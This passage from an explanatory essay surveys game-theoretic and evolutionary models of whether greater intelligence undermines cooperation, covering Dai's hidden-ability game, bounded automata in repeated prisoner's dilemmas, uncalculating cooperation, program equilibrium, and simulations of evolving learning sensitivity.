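Seeman also proved that strict competition rules out the effect. In a two-player constant-sum game, such as a zero-sum game, the payoffs always add up to the same total. Each player has a strategy that guarantees him a certain amount whatever his opponent does, and in equilibrium he gets exactly that amount. If none of his payoffs falls, the same strategy still guarantees him at least as much, so no new equilibrium can leave him worse off, however his opponent's payoffs have changed.

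The result still holds if only one player's actions have costs, but it can fail when both players' actions do. In one of Seeman's examples, removing a player's costs lowers his payoff from 2.5 to 2, even though the rewards before costs always add up to 6. Haggling over a house isn't strict competition either, since buyer and seller both lose if there is no sale. Schelling's bet works by making that outcome a real possibility.

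At the other extreme, all players want the same outcome. Scarsini, Bassan and colleagues (2003) studied games with one combination of payoffs that is best for everyone. If the players' information is good enough to make that combination possible, it is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium with poorer information gives any player more. In a stag hunt, though, better-informed hunters may still hunt hares instead of the stag. Scarsini, Bassan and colleagues also showed that when players disagree about which outcome is best, there is a game with the same possible payoffs in which some player would prefer worse information.

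### Counting to the last round

In most of the games above, only one player gains an ability. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds, both players can lose by being able to reason backwards from the last round, because this reasoning leads them to defect in every round.

More elaborate strategies don't help. If two strategies lead to any cooperation, there is a last round in which either player cooperates. With the payoffs from the cap swap, a player who cooperates in that round would gain 1 by defecting instead. He would lose nothing afterwards. He was already going to get 2 in every remaining round, and he can still get at least 2 by defecting in all of them, however his partner reacts. So the two strategies are not an equilibrium. Two players with unlimited ability therefore each earn 200 over 100 rounds, when they could have earned 600.

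*Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (Neyman, 1985) shows that limiting the complexity of players' strategies can make cooperation possible. Each player must use a finite automaton, a simple model of a computer with a fixed number of internal states. The automaton has a move for each state and a rule that selects the next state from the current one and the other player's last move. Cooperating until the other player defects, and then always defecting, takes two states.

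An automaton needs many more states, at least 100, to wait until round 100 to defect. Against a partner who always cooperates, it receives the same input in every round, so once it returns to an earlier state, it repeats the same cycle. With only 99 states, it must return to an earlier state by round 100, so its move in that round will be one it has already made, and if it has cooperated in all 99 previous rounds, it will cooperate again.

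Suppose both players use the two-state strategy and neither can have more than 99 states. Neither can then wait until round 100 to defect. A first defection in round 99 would gain 1 but lose 4 in round 100, and an earlier one would lose more, so both cooperate to the end and earn 600.

Players who can't count the rounds can cooperate, but Neyman's theorem also allows cooperation between players with enough states to count them. As Neyman restates it in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, the theorem applies to any whole number *k* and a game with a large enough number of rounds *T*. If both automata have between *T*^(1/*k*) and *T*^*k* states, there is an equilibrium in which the average payoff is within 1/*k* of full cooperation. If 10,000 rounds were enough for *k* = 2, the players could have anything from 100 to 100 million states and come within half a point of 6 a round. One way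 to achieve this is to begin with a long, irregular series of moves that each player must reproduce exactly, which uses up the states they would need for counting.

Cooperation becomes impossible again if the automata are large enough. With about 10³⁰ states, a player could carry out any strategy in a game of 100 rounds, and two such players would defect throughout.

*Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* shows that, in long games, limiting one of the two players is enough to sustain cooperation. In the game of 100 rounds, suppose a player with at most 98 states uses the two-state strategy against someone with no limit. The unlimited player does best by cooperating 99 times and defecting in the last round, which earns her 601 and her partner 595. He would like to defect in round 99, before she does, but he can't count that far, so cooperating is the best he can do.

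In a population where pairs form at random and everyone can recognise an unlimited player, the first few unlimited players would earn slightly more than everyone else, 601 against about 600. But when two of them met, they would get only 200 each. Once they made up more than about one in 400 of the population, they would earn less on average than the limited players, and selection could act on that loss.

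The outcome again depends on what players know about each other. If unlimited players were rare and could not recognise each other, each would cooperate until the last round, and two who met would get 596 each. Unlimited players would then score 1 point more than limited players as long as they were a small share of the population. *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982) makes the related argument that uncertainty about a partner's options, motives or behaviour can explain why people in experiments cooperate in games of known length.

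### Players who model each other

Predicting another player is harder than counting rounds. In *Dynamics of Internal Models in Game Players* (1998), Taiji and Ikegami simulated players who learn about their partners during a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player trained a small neural network to predict how the partner would respond to its own moves, giving older rounds less weight. The player then compared every possible sequence of its next ten moves and chose the one with the highest predicted score.

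This worked well against partners with a fixed strategy. One of them played tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move. The learner discovered this and cooperated for more than 100 rounds. Against a more forgiving partner, which retaliated only after two defections in a row, the learner found that it could defect every other round without retaliation.

Two learners did much worse together, even though each initially assumed the other was playing tit-for-tat. Cooperation soon broke down, and after 210 rounds of complicated play both settled on permanent defection. Each learner's moves kept changing the strategy it was trying to predict.

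More sophisticated players, who also modelled how their partners saw them, failed to sustain cooperation too. Each expected to get away with an occasional defection because it assumed its partner still took it for a tit-for-tat player. Both made this assumption, so both defected and cooperation collapsed. When a sophisticated player met a simpler learner, they cooperated for about 50 rounds before both defected permanently.

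Both players in such a pair end up earning less than two tit-for-tat players would, although a player who learns does well against a partner who doesn't. It is less clear that greater ability caused this, because pairs with smaller networks reached permanent defection sooner, after 90 rounds instead of 210. They were quicker to conclude that the partner would always defect. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' agent, which infers what its partners want, promoted cooperation, so the effect of modelling others may depend on what the model includes.

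Taiji and Ikegami found that less exact modelling could help players cooperate. Some pairs settled into lasting cooperation when players stopped learning once their model of the partner was nearly perfect, or accepted any model within a certain accuracy. In some of these cases, each player had misunderstood the other.

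## Could smart players escape by hiding their ability or committing to cooperate?

Suppose a single smart player joins a large population of ordinary ones in Dai's game. If nobody recognises her, she averages 2.5 a round, because she can safely defect in unpublished rounds. If everyone recognises and shuns her, she gets 0. If the others could be sure she would cooperate in every round, they would cooperate with her and she would get 2, the same as they do.

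She can therefore avoid the loss by keeping her ability secret, or by convincing others that she won't misuse it. Secrecy earns her more, but only if it is fairly reliable. If there is more than a one in five chance that everyone discovers her ability at the start and shuns her from then on, she can expect to earn less than the 2 a round she would have earned without it.

### Acting dull

One reader of Dai's essay objected that, in the model, being smart hurts players only when others know they are smart. The reader argued that if Dai were right about evolution, people would probably have many adaptations for hiding their intelligence.

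Dai replied that our ancestors lived in tribes with a lot of gossip, so a clever person hiding their ability would have had to act dull almost all the time and give up most of the benefits of being clever. Acting dull convinces people only if it means passing up real gains. A woman who knows a better way to trap fish can't use it where her neighbours might see, but she still needs the extra food that a larger brain uses. In Dai's game, a perfectly hidden ability is worth only 0.5 a round, so it wouldn't spread if its burden on the body outweighed that gain.

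Another reader suggested acting dull in public but using one's intelligence in private. Dai can't easily dismiss this, since his model requires private rounds. The strategy would work less well if much of the value of intelligence comes from things others can see, such as tools, plans and good advice.

Gossip also makes cheating riskier. If the smart player would lose everyone's trust for good after a leak, then at a discount factor of 0.9 she does better to cooperate in private too once the chance of a leak is more than 1 in 18. Dai's answer therefore works best in a community where gossip reliably reveals who is clever but seldom reveals whether they have cheated.

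### Being dull where it matters

Robin Hanson proposed a different escape in the 2003 exchange. Dai took him to be saying that a clever person could either stay dull in some areas or fake being dull in all of them. Dai thought the first was not an equilibrium and the second gave up too much of the benefit. Hanson defended the first, arguing that people are smart in some areas, but the mechanisms behind this aren't good enough to fake dullness in others, so people are actually dull there. He thought this could be an equilibrium because those who tried to fake it often got caught.

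Hanson's example was economics. He suggested that evolution made people bad at thinking carefully about it to protect their cherished misconceptions about the social world. Economists tend to be among the best at it. Hanson said they usually can't hide this, because others notice that they are willing to cross sacred moral boundaries and are wary of them. He added that economists probably are less trustworthy on average, and mentioned experiments comparing them with other people, but didn't name any. Economists' training could also explain such a difference.

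In Dai's game, a player who really can't tell which rounds are private is safe to deal with and earns 2. A player who only pretends she can't tell does better than that only if she escapes detection more than four times in five, so Hanson's equilibrium doesn't require people to be very good at spotting fakers.

But it would make the social disadvantage of intelligence a weaker explanation of why humans are not more intelligent. Natural selection could have limited only the kinds of cleverness that alarm others and kept improving the rest. Fear of clever cheats would hold back intelligence in general only if skill at cheating is hard to separate from other abilities, so that whatever makes people better at designing a fish trap also makes them better at noticing when nobody is watching.

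### Would smart players choose to cooperate?

In 2009 Dai defended his model against Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who was developing a new theory of rational choice. Dai's argument relies on causal decision theory, under which people should choose the action that will cause the best results. A smart player following it should therefore defect in unpublished rounds, where her choice has no later consequences for her.

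Yudkowsky's alternative, timeless decision theory, starts from the fact that people can sometimes predict someone's decision by going through the same reasoning. Under this theory, a person should choose as though she were deciding the outcome of that reasoning wherever it takes place, including in the minds of people predicting her.

The two theories give different answers to Newcomb's problem. Someone who predicts people's choices very reliably offers you an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box. You may take both or only the closed one. She has already put $1 million in the closed box if she predicted you would take it alone, and left it empty otherwise. Causal decision theory recommends taking both because your choice can't change what is in the closed box, and people who follow it usually leave with $1,000. Followers of timeless decision theory take only the closed box and usually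 leave with $1 million.

Yudkowsky argued that smart players in Dai's game are in a similar position. An ordinary player can't tell which rounds are private, but he can predict what smart players would do in them. If their reasoning leads them to defect, he will shun them and they will get 0, but if it leads them to cooperate, he will trust them and they will get 2. Smart players who understand this will cooperate, even in private. Yudkowsky accepted that they could still lose if ordinary players couldn't follow their reasoning, wrongly expected them to defect and knew for certain which players were smart. But he thought this would hardly be the smart players' fault.

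Dai answered that many people in the past must have been unable to follow the reasoning of smarter ones. If an ordinary player can't follow a smart player's reasoning, his decision doesn't depend on what she concludes, so she should defect. He can learn to expect this without game theory, by meeting a few smart players who defect. Yudkowsky pointed out that the ordinary player wouldn't learn to expect defection if the smart players cooperated.

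Dai then asked what would happen if a mutation made one smart player defect in private. If all smart players have cooperated in every round until then, and everyone trusts them, they average 2 while the mutant averages 2.5, so her type spreads. But if all smart players defect in private and ordinary players shun them for it, a lone honest one gains nothing and her type doesn't spread, because ordinary players shun her too.

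Honest smart players would eventually suffer for what the mutants do. Suppose one player in five is smart, the discount factor is 0.9, and ordinary players can't tell honest smart players from the mutants, who secretly defect. Once more than a third of smart players are mutants, ordinary players as a group would do better to shun all smart players. But no single ordinary player gains by breaking with custom until the share reaches about 81 per cent, so the mutants could spread a long way before anyone reacted. Yudkowsky had already acknowledged that followers of his theory could suffer in a similar way. If other smart players followed causal decision theory and ordinary players couldn't tell the two groups apart, ordinary players would expect both to defect. He treated this as another case of the mistaken belief that smart players will defect.

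Dai replied that the belief wasn't really mistaken. He concluded that either timeless decision theory also recommends defecting in private rounds or evolution could never have produced it, but he wasn't sure which. Yudkowsky agreed that evolution had not produced it. He said evolutionary stability was a separate matter from his theory, because organisms don't simulate each other's reasoning. He thought evolution had instead given people a sense of honour, because our ancestors couldn't tell exactly when they were unobserved. But he thought an agent could come to follow his theory in other ways. For example, an agent that followed causal decision theory and expected others to predict its future choices would have reason to change how it made them.

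Dai replied that nothing Yudkowsky had said counted against his essay's account of how intelligence evolved, since timeless decision theory was invented too recently to have affected human evolution. He left open what would happen from now on, though he doubted that an agent should simply use the theory throughout.

On the first question, Dai's reply works if people judge the smart as a class. If they can judge individuals, the mutant's advantage may disappear. Suppose they detect and shun half of all secret defectors. A secret defector can then expect only 1.25 a round, while an honest smart player can expect about 1.33 even if others mistake her for a defector and shun her a third of the time. So it matters a great deal whether people can see how someone makes decisions, instead of having to judge her by how clever she is.

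### Cooperating without looking

A colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper makes a better impression than one who first asks how long it is. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) offers a model of why people trust those who help without working out what they would give up.

In their "envelope game", the first player receives an envelope in each round. The envelope contains the size of the temptation to defect, which is usually low but occasionally high. She can open the envelope or leave it closed, and then she cooperates or defects. Her partner sees both choices and decides whether to continue. If he does, there is another round with probability *w*.

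She gets *a* when she cooperates. When she defects, she gets *c*ₗ if the temptation is low, which happens with probability *p*, and *c*ₕ if it is high. Her partner gains when she cooperates, but loses so much when she defects that he would rather not deal with someone who cooperates only when the temptation is low.

For example, let *a* = 1, *c*ₗ = 2, *c*ₕ = 12, *p* = 0.9 and *w* = 0.8, and suppose her partner gets 1 when she cooperates and −10 when she defects. Her expected total depends on how strict he is:

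| First player | Partner leaves if she looks | Partner leaves only if she defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates without looking | 5 | 5 |
| Looks, but always cooperates | 1 | 5 |
| Looks, and cooperates only when the temptation is low | 2.1 | 7.5 |
| Always defects | 3 | 3 |

If the partner lets her look, she does best by waiting for the high temptation and then defecting. This gives her 7.5, but he loses about 0.36 on average. If he leaves as soon as she looks, her best choice is to cooperate without looking, and they each get 5.

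Cooperating without looking is an equilibrium when

*a*/(1 − *w*) ≥ *p* × *c*ₗ + (1 − *p*) × *c*ₕ.

The left side is the value of a lasting relationship, which is 5 in the example, and the right side is the average temptation, which is 3. Someone who looks and still cooperates must resist even the highest temptation, so that behaviour is an equilibrium only if *a*/(1 − *w*) is at least *c*ₕ. Here it isn't, because 5 is less than 12. So not looking matters when a relationship is worth more than the average temptation but less than the largest one.

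Hoffman and colleagues showed that if there is even a small chance that a player will look, her partner has a reason to object to looking, even though it does him no harm by itself. Someone who has looked may be about to defect.

Players don't have to work any of this out. Simulations started from 10,000 random mixtures of strategies and let successful strategies spread. Some populations came to cooperate without looking, while others ended up with first players who always defected and partners who mostly left immediately. The second outcome is an equilibrium whatever the payoffs, so the model explains how uncalculating trust can persist but doesn't guarantee that it will arise.

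Hoffman and colleagues also considered a version in which looking reveals how likely the two players are to meet again, which is close to what Dai's smart players know. This version suggests that people may have evolved or learned not to consider whether anyone is watching, so that others can rely on them when nobody is. The smart player's problem would then be using her ability, and she could keep it for other purposes as long as her friends could see that she didn't use it on them.

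The model may also explain the wariness that Hanson described. If people treat a value as sacred, someone who calculates what she would gain by giving it up seems less likely to protect it, even if she decides to keep it. Hoffman and colleagues cite research finding that observers judge people more harshly the longer they consider such a trade.

All this assumes that nobody can look secretly. Hoffman and colleagues defend the assumption on the grounds that gathering information is often visible, for instance in the questions a person asks or how long she takes to answer. They compare their account with one by the economist Robert Frank, who argued that love makes a person trustworthy because someone who is visibly in love can't choose to leave tomorrow. Critics replied that people could evolve to be in love today and leave tomorrow anyway. Hoffman and colleagues need only the weaker assumption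 that a person can't secretly weigh the downsides today. But a very quick thinker might need no questions and hardly any time, so the assumption is least secure for the people Dai was writing about.

People don't always need a long relationship to gain from not looking, which may help smart players. Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game*, modelled two players who meet only once. The second player sees whether the first has looked before deciding whether to deal with her, so not looking can make the first player a more attractive partner. But she has no future trust to protect, so she will cooperate without looking only if cooperation is in her own interest on average.

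### Do people trust those who don't calculate?

Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, tested the idea in two experiments with economic games. In the first, people could find out what cooperating would cost them before they decided, or choose without knowing. In the second, the experimenters measured how long people spent considering the cost. In both experiments, people were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could see how they made the decision. Observers trusted uncalculating cooperators more than calculating ones, and the uncalculating cooperators were in fact more trustworthy.

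An attempt to repeat the study failed, according to its entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*. The attempt was part of a project by Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), described in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*. They repeated 26 online experiments, with an average of 1,018 participants instead of the original 292. Fourteen of the 26 (54 per cent) succeeded, and the effects were on average less than half as large as in the original studies. A replication failed if it found no statistically significant effect in the original direction. The project tested only one finding from each paper, so this failure doesn't necessarily apply to everything Jordan and colleagues reported.

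*Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers* also provides evidence in their favour. In its five later experiments, people again trusted helpers more if the helpers had not considered the personal cost. People who punished others without considering the cost did not gain trust in the same way. Together, these studies make it plausible that observers prefer uncalculating helpers, but they are weaker evidence that the effect is large enough to have shaped human evolution.

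People also seem to care whether someone knew that a good deed might be useful. In *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness*, Gambetta and Przepiorka (2014) had people divide money generously or meanly, then play a second game in which another player decided whether to trust them. Only some knew from the start that their first choice might matter later. Generous people were most persuasive when they hadn't known this and the other player could be sure that the report of their generosity was true. Many reports could be false, and mean people who could lie about their choice did so and then betrayed the trust they received.

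A smart player in Dai's game can't earn trust this way. The others hear only about published rounds, and she knew in advance which rounds those would be. Her perfect record would look the same if she had defected in every private round. The same record is much stronger evidence that an ordinary player cooperates, because he couldn't tell which rounds would be published.

A smart player also can't prove her honesty by making a sacrifice. In *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, contributing at a personal loss can show that someone is trustworthy, even if the contribution benefits nobody, because patient people are more willing both to contribute and to repay trust later. But Dai's honest and dishonest smart players may be equally patient. At a discount factor of 0.9, being trusted is worth 20 in total to an honest smart player and 25 to one who defects in private, so the dishonest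 player would make any sacrifice the honest one would.

Observers might instead become better at reading people's intentions, which would put deceivers under pressure to hide them better. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* considers this arms race and notes that one side may gain an advantage. Which side does so depends partly on how much each has at stake. When 5 per cent of the players in Dai's game are secret defectors, recognising and refusing them would be worth 0.2 a round to an ordinary player, while escaping recognition would be worth about 2.4 to each defector. Selection would then act more strongly on concealment than on detection. Detection would become more valuable as defectors became more common, because ordinary players would meet them more often.

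### When nobody can see the thinking

Adam Bear and David Rand (2016), in *Intuition, deliberation, and the evolution of cooperation*, modelled players who can think without others noticing. Some meetings belong to a lasting relationship, in which defectors can't exploit cooperators, and the rest are one-off prisoner's dilemmas. A player can act on intuition, making the same choice in both kinds of meeting, or deliberate to find out which kind it is and choose accordingly. Deliberating reduces her payoff by an amount that varies at random, and she relies on intuition when that amount is above her own limit.

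Suppose a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives her partner 4. If both cooperate, each gains 3. In a one-off meeting, a player who defects against a cooperator gains 4, and the cooperator loses 1. In a lasting relationship, both players get 0 unless both cooperate.

If everyone else cooperates in lasting relationships, an intuitive cooperator gets 3 more than an intuitive defector in those relationships and 1 less in one-off meetings. Cooperation is therefore the better intuition when more than a quarter of meetings are part of lasting relationships. Deliberation then helps an intuitive cooperator only in one-off meetings, where she can gain 1 by defecting.

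Bear and Rand's simulations produced two main kinds of population. When lasting relationships were rare, players always defected and never deliberated. When more than about 30 per cent of meetings were part of lasting relationships, players cooperated by intuition but sometimes deliberated, which either confirmed that choice or switched it to defection. Deliberation didn't evolve to turn intuitive defectors into cooperators, because where most people defect by intuition, a player who works out that cooperation could benefit both sides will seldom find a partner who has done the same.

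In the model, easier thinking can eventually leave everyone worse off. Suppose 60 per cent of meetings are part of lasting relationships and deliberating reduces a player's payoff by an amount equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Deliberating is worthwhile whenever the reduction is less than 0.4, because it has a 40 per cent chance of saving 1. Players then cooperate in 60 per cent of one-off meetings and average 2.44. If the reduction were halved for everyone, they would cooperate in only 20 per cent of one-off meetings and average 1.88. But the first player to find thinking this easy would average 2.52, slightly more than everyone else. The ability would therefore spread, so a loss of this kind can't explain why humans aren't smarter.

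Experiments don't consistently support the idea that people's first impulse is to cooperate. *Rethinking spontaneous giving* reports that extreme time pressure and mental exhaustion make people more selfish. It also questions whether people can apply everyday habits to an unfamiliar experiment without effort, since they must first recognise that the two situations are alike. If they can't, intuition may be less cooperative in a laboratory than Bear and Rand's model suggests. Bear and Rand's argument about why people deliberate could still hold in familiar situations.

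### Players who can read each other's programs

A player who could show others exactly how she decides wouldn't need to rely on a quick answer or an honest face. In *Program equilibrium*, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) studied games in which each player submits a computer program to choose a move. Each program can read the other's code before choosing.

In a single prisoner's dilemma with Dai's payoffs, suppose both players submit this program: "If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect." The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. A player who submitted anything else would face defection and get at most 0. Neither can gain by changing programs, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though the players meet only once and nobody will hear what happened. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium.

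This is consistent with the usual argument for defecting in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, which assumes that one player's choice doesn't affect the other's. Here, a player who rewrites her program to defect also changes what the other program does. Tennenholtz's players can therefore achieve something like what Yudkowsky wanted from timeless decision theory while still choosing their programs for ordinary causal reasons.

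Tennenholtz also proved, more generally, that programs that read each other can sustain any average payoffs possible in the game, as long as each player gets at least as much as she could guarantee herself against hostile opponents. That guaranteed amount is 0 in Dai's prisoner's dilemma.

Comparing texts is a fragile method, because two programs that behave identically will defect against each other if one of them contains an extra space. Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano and colleagues, including Yudkowsky, proposed a more flexible method in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Their program looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Two such programs can cooperate even if their code differs. A theorem in logic guarantees that the proof exists, although each program's choice seems to depend on the other's.

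If players in Dai's game could publish their programs, a smart player could show that hers cooperates with everyone in good standing, in private rounds as well as public ones. Ordinary players would have no reason to shun her, so she would earn 2 instead of 0, though still less than the 2.5 she could get by cheating undetected. A mutant whose program defected in private would lose the advantage Dai described, because others could read the instruction to defect. The smart player would gain nothing from her ability within the game, but she could use it openly for everything else.

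This works only if the others understand the program they read and can be sure it is the one that will make her decisions. Checking that two texts are identical takes almost no intelligence, but ordinary players might miss an exception in a long program written by a much cleverer player.

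## Does evolution in these models favour ever more intelligence?

Dai fixed the share of smart players in advance and compared what smart and ordinary players earned. If children inherit their parents' ability, the most successful members of each generation determine how able the next one is. Ability might then keep rising, settle at some level or disappear. Several models let ability evolve this way, but they define it differently, and only some include a penalty for having it.

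### Networks that can grow

McNally and colleagues gave each of 50 simulated individuals a small neural network, a set of connected units. The network calculated the probability that the player would cooperate in the next round from the player's own payoff and the partner's payoff in the previous one. Each network had up to ten computing neurons and up to ten memory neurons between its inputs and its output. An individual with none of these neurons either always cooperated or always defected.

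Each individual played a repeated game with every other. An individual's fitness was its average payoff per round minus a penalty for the size of its network, and fitter individuals were more likely to reproduce. Offspring inherited the parent's network, sometimes with altered connections or with one neuron added or removed. The prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game each had ten runs of 50,000 generations.

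McNally and colleagues measured selection for intelligence as the covariance between fitness and the number of neurons, which is positive when individuals with more neurons tend to be fitter. In the prisoner's dilemma, this selection was strongest while cooperation was spreading from near zero. In the snowdrift game, it peaked when cooperation was just above 23 per cent, the level they give for players who meet only once.

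Extra neurons are useful at these moments because partners differ. If everyone defects, a network that can tell partners apart has nobody to cooperate with and still incurs the penalty. Once some partners return cooperation, it can cooperate with them and refuse the rest. This advantage doesn't last, because when conditional cooperators are common, individuals that always cooperate can do well with fewer neurons, so they multiply. Defectors then spread by exploiting them, cooperation collapses and the cycle starts again.

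Complex strategies could also make further complexity more useful. In the snowdrift game, selection for larger networks was stronger when more players used strategies resembling tit for tat. In the prisoner's dilemma, this happened only when at least half of all moves were cooperative. Some networks learned to recognise constant defectors, and others cooperated at first to win trust and then defected. McNally and colleagues call this a Machiavellian arms race. But no network could have more than 20 of these neurons, so the simulations can show when selection favours more intelligence but not whether that selection would ever stop.

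The rank correlation between network size and cooperation was −0.23 in the prisoner's dilemma and +0.0089 in the snowdrift game. A rank correlation runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the order of the values.

PhilGoetz (2012) disputed the snowdrift result in *Intelligence as a bad*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He argued that the paper's graph shows less cooperation on average with larger networks in both games, and that the rank test obscures this. Suppose six populations, ordered from the smallest networks to the largest, cooperate 50, 20, 21, 22, 23 and 24 per cent of the time. The rank correlation is positive (+0.14) because cooperation rises at four of the five steps, even though the population with the smallest networks cooperates more than twice as often as any other.

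This criticism of the test is fair, but it makes little difference here. Even if the test were the right one, a correlation of 0.0089 is so close to zero that the snowdrift result would be hardly any evidence that intelligence helps cooperation.

Goetz compared intelligence to pollution, arguing that it benefits the individual but harms society. He suggested that human intelligence may have stopped rising at the point where any more would make society worse off. A commenter called Manfred objected that this assumes selection between groups can overcome selection between individuals. Goetz replied that the evidence supports group selection and that the mathematical arguments against it are flawed.

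He also said he wasn't suggesting that higher intelligence harms the individual who has it. But if it doesn't, it would keep spreading within a single mixed population however much it harmed the population as a whole, like the ability to defect in the earlier example. Goetz's ceiling requires separate groups in which the less intelligent groups grow faster, but McNally and colleagues simulated only single populations. Another commenter, JoshuaZ, pointed out that the games also contain nothing like inventions and discoveries, which he considered the main way intelligence has benefited society.

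### Learners that respond to payoffs

Marta Couto, Fernando Santos and Christian Hilbe let payoff sensitivity evolve in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, published in May 2026. They impose no penalty on higher sensitivity, so if selection stops raising it, the reason must be how other players respond.

The model has two time scales. In the short run, two players with fixed sensitivities play the same game over and over. At each step, chance picks one of them to reconsider. That player compares the current payoff with what the other option would have paid if the partner's choice stayed the same, and switches with probability

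1/(1 + e^(−β × gain)),

where β is the player's sensitivity and the gain is the other option's payoff minus the current one. At β = 0 the player switches half of the time, whatever the payoffs. At β = 2, a player who could gain 0.5 switches with probability 0.73, and one who would lose 0.5 switches with probability 0.27.

This process determines how much each player earns on average. In the long run, players who earn more have more offspring, who inherit their sensitivity with occasional small changes. The simulations began with populations of 10,000 or 20,000 players whose sensitivity was zero.

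The cap swap shows what happens in a typical prisoner's dilemma. Defecting gains 1 whatever the partner does, so in the long run a player with sensitivity β cooperates with probability 1/(1 + e^β). That is 50 per cent at β = 0 and about 12 per cent at β = 2. These are the average payoffs:

| Cap swap | Partner's β is 0 | Partner's β is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Own β is 0 | 4.00 | 2.10 |
| Own β is 2 | 4.38 | 2.48 |

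The more sensitive learner earns 0.38 more against either partner, so sensitivity spreads. But when everyone is more sensitive, they average 2.48 instead of 4. Further increases benefit the individual just as much, and the average falls towards 2. Couto and colleagues found this outcome in most prisoner's dilemmas.

The exceptions are games where defecting against a cooperator gains very little. A partner who sees you cooperate therefore often cooperates too, but defects more reliably if you defect. A learner can profit from cooperating now and then because this encourages the partner to do the same. In these games, selection can stop at a finite sensitivity.

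### Why the noisier learner can earn more

In the snowdrift example, two players who both shovel get 1 each. If only one shovels, the shoveller gets 0.1 and the other gets 1.5. If neither does, both get 0. Each player prefers the equilibrium where the other shovels alone to the one where they shovel alone.

Two learners with sensitivity 2 are in one of these equilibria in 63 per cent of rounds, and two with sensitivity 16 in 91 per cent. Sensitive learners therefore spend less time both shovelling or both waiting. When a learner with sensitivity 2 meets one with sensitivity 16, the switching rule gives these shares of rounds:

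| Share of rounds | Sensitive player shovels | Sensitive player waits |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy player shovels | 7% | 35% |
| Noisy player waits | 42% | 16% |

The noisy player averages 0.735 and the sensitive one 0.628. When the noisy player is shovelling alone, stopping would lose only 0.1, so given the chance, the noisy player stops 45 per cent of the time. A sensitive player in the same position would stop only 17 per cent of the time. When both are waiting and getting nothing, either could gain 0.1 by shovelling. The sensitive player does so 83 per cent of the time and the noisy player 55 per cent, so the sensitive player is more likely to give in first. When that happens, the noisy player gets 1.5 a round.

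Noise also makes the noisy player leave this good position, but less often, because leaving would lose 0.5. Overall, the sensitive player therefore shovels alone more often than the noisy one. A careful person with a careless housemate may end up doing most of the washing-up for a similar reason.

Earning more than one's partner isn't enough for selection, however. These are the average payoffs for every combination of the two sensitivities:

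| Snowdrift example | Partner is noisy | Partner is sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 0.618 | 0.735 |
| Sensitive | 0.628 | 0.727 |

A noisy newcomer among sensitive learners earns slightly more than they do, 0.735 against 0.727, and a sensitive newcomer among noisy learners also earns more than they do. If these were the only two types, they would balance with about 45 per cent of the population noisy.

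When sensitivity can take any value, selection raises it from zero to 5.58 and stops there, because slightly less or more sensitive mutants cannot spread. Learners at that level earn an average payoff of about 0.63, while extremely sensitive learners would average almost 0.8 among themselves. The first learner to become much more sensitive would not benefit, even though all would gain if they changed together.

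So this is a real limit on an ability that carries no fitness penalty of its own. It arises in all snowdrift games where a lone shoveller gains less by shovelling than a person gains by leaving the work to a willing partner. McNally and colleagues' snowdrift payoffs meet this condition, although their larger networks were often at an advantage. More neurons let a player remember and compute more, which is different from responding more exactly to payoffs.

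But in the example, the noisy newcomer's advantage over the sensitive population is only about 1 per cent, so a slight benefit from sensitivity elsewhere in life could outweigh it.

### When the population splits

Stag hunts can divide the population into two types. Suppose the stag is worth 5 to each hunter if both hunt it, a hare is worth 3, and hunting stag alone yields nothing. Two extremely sensitive learners nearly always end up hunting hares, the safer choice, and average 3. Two learners who choose at random average 2.75.

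A sensitive learner paired with a random one keeps copying its partner's latest choice. They hunt the same animal three quarters of the time, and half of those times it is the stag. Both average 3.375, more than either would earn with a partner of its own type. If one type becomes common, the other gains an advantage, so both survive. In a population of only these two types, random learners would make up three eighths and everyone would average about 3.14.

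In the stag hunt that Couto and colleagues simulated, sensitivity rose to 3.01 before the population split into two groups. One group became noisier and the other more sensitive, and both benefited. Couto and colleagues found such splits only in stag hunts where hunting hares was the safer choice. If hunting stag is safer, greater sensitivity helps hunters coordinate on the better outcome, and selection raises sensitivity without limit.

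They also found a few games in which cooperating is best whatever the partner does, but sensitivity can still settle at a finite value. This happens when the population starts out noisy, whereas a population that starts out sensitive enough keeps becoming more sensitive. Whether there is a ceiling can therefore depend on the population's starting point as well as on the game.

Groups of three produced the same range of outcomes as pairs. The learning rule matters more than group size. Couto and colleagues tried four other rules, including two forms of reinforcement learning, in which players repeat choices that have earned high payoffs. Results for a given game could be quite different from one rule to another, but under each rule sensitivity stopped rising in some games. These were mostly games with more than one equilibrium, such as the snowdrift game and the stag hunt.

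### When deception has a cost

Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, studied the ability to deceive. Each individual inherits a cognitive level, a whole number from 1 upwards. Level 1 doesn't reduce fitness, and each higher level reduces it by more. Individuals also inherit preferences, which needn't match the payoffs that determine how many offspring they have. For example, someone might prefer mutual cooperation to cheating a cooperator, even though cheating would give them a higher payoff.

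When two players of different levels meet, the higher-level player has some chance of deceiving the other. If she succeeds, she knows what he wants and can make him believe anything about what she will do. If she fails, or if their levels are equal, each can see the other's preferences and respond to them.

In this model, a population playing the prisoner's dilemma can be stable only if everyone cooperates and has the lowest cognitive level. If there is less cooperation, mutants can invade by recognising and cooperating with each other while otherwise behaving like the rest of the population. If everyone always cooperates, a higher cognitive level has no use but still reduces fitness, so individuals with lower levels do better.

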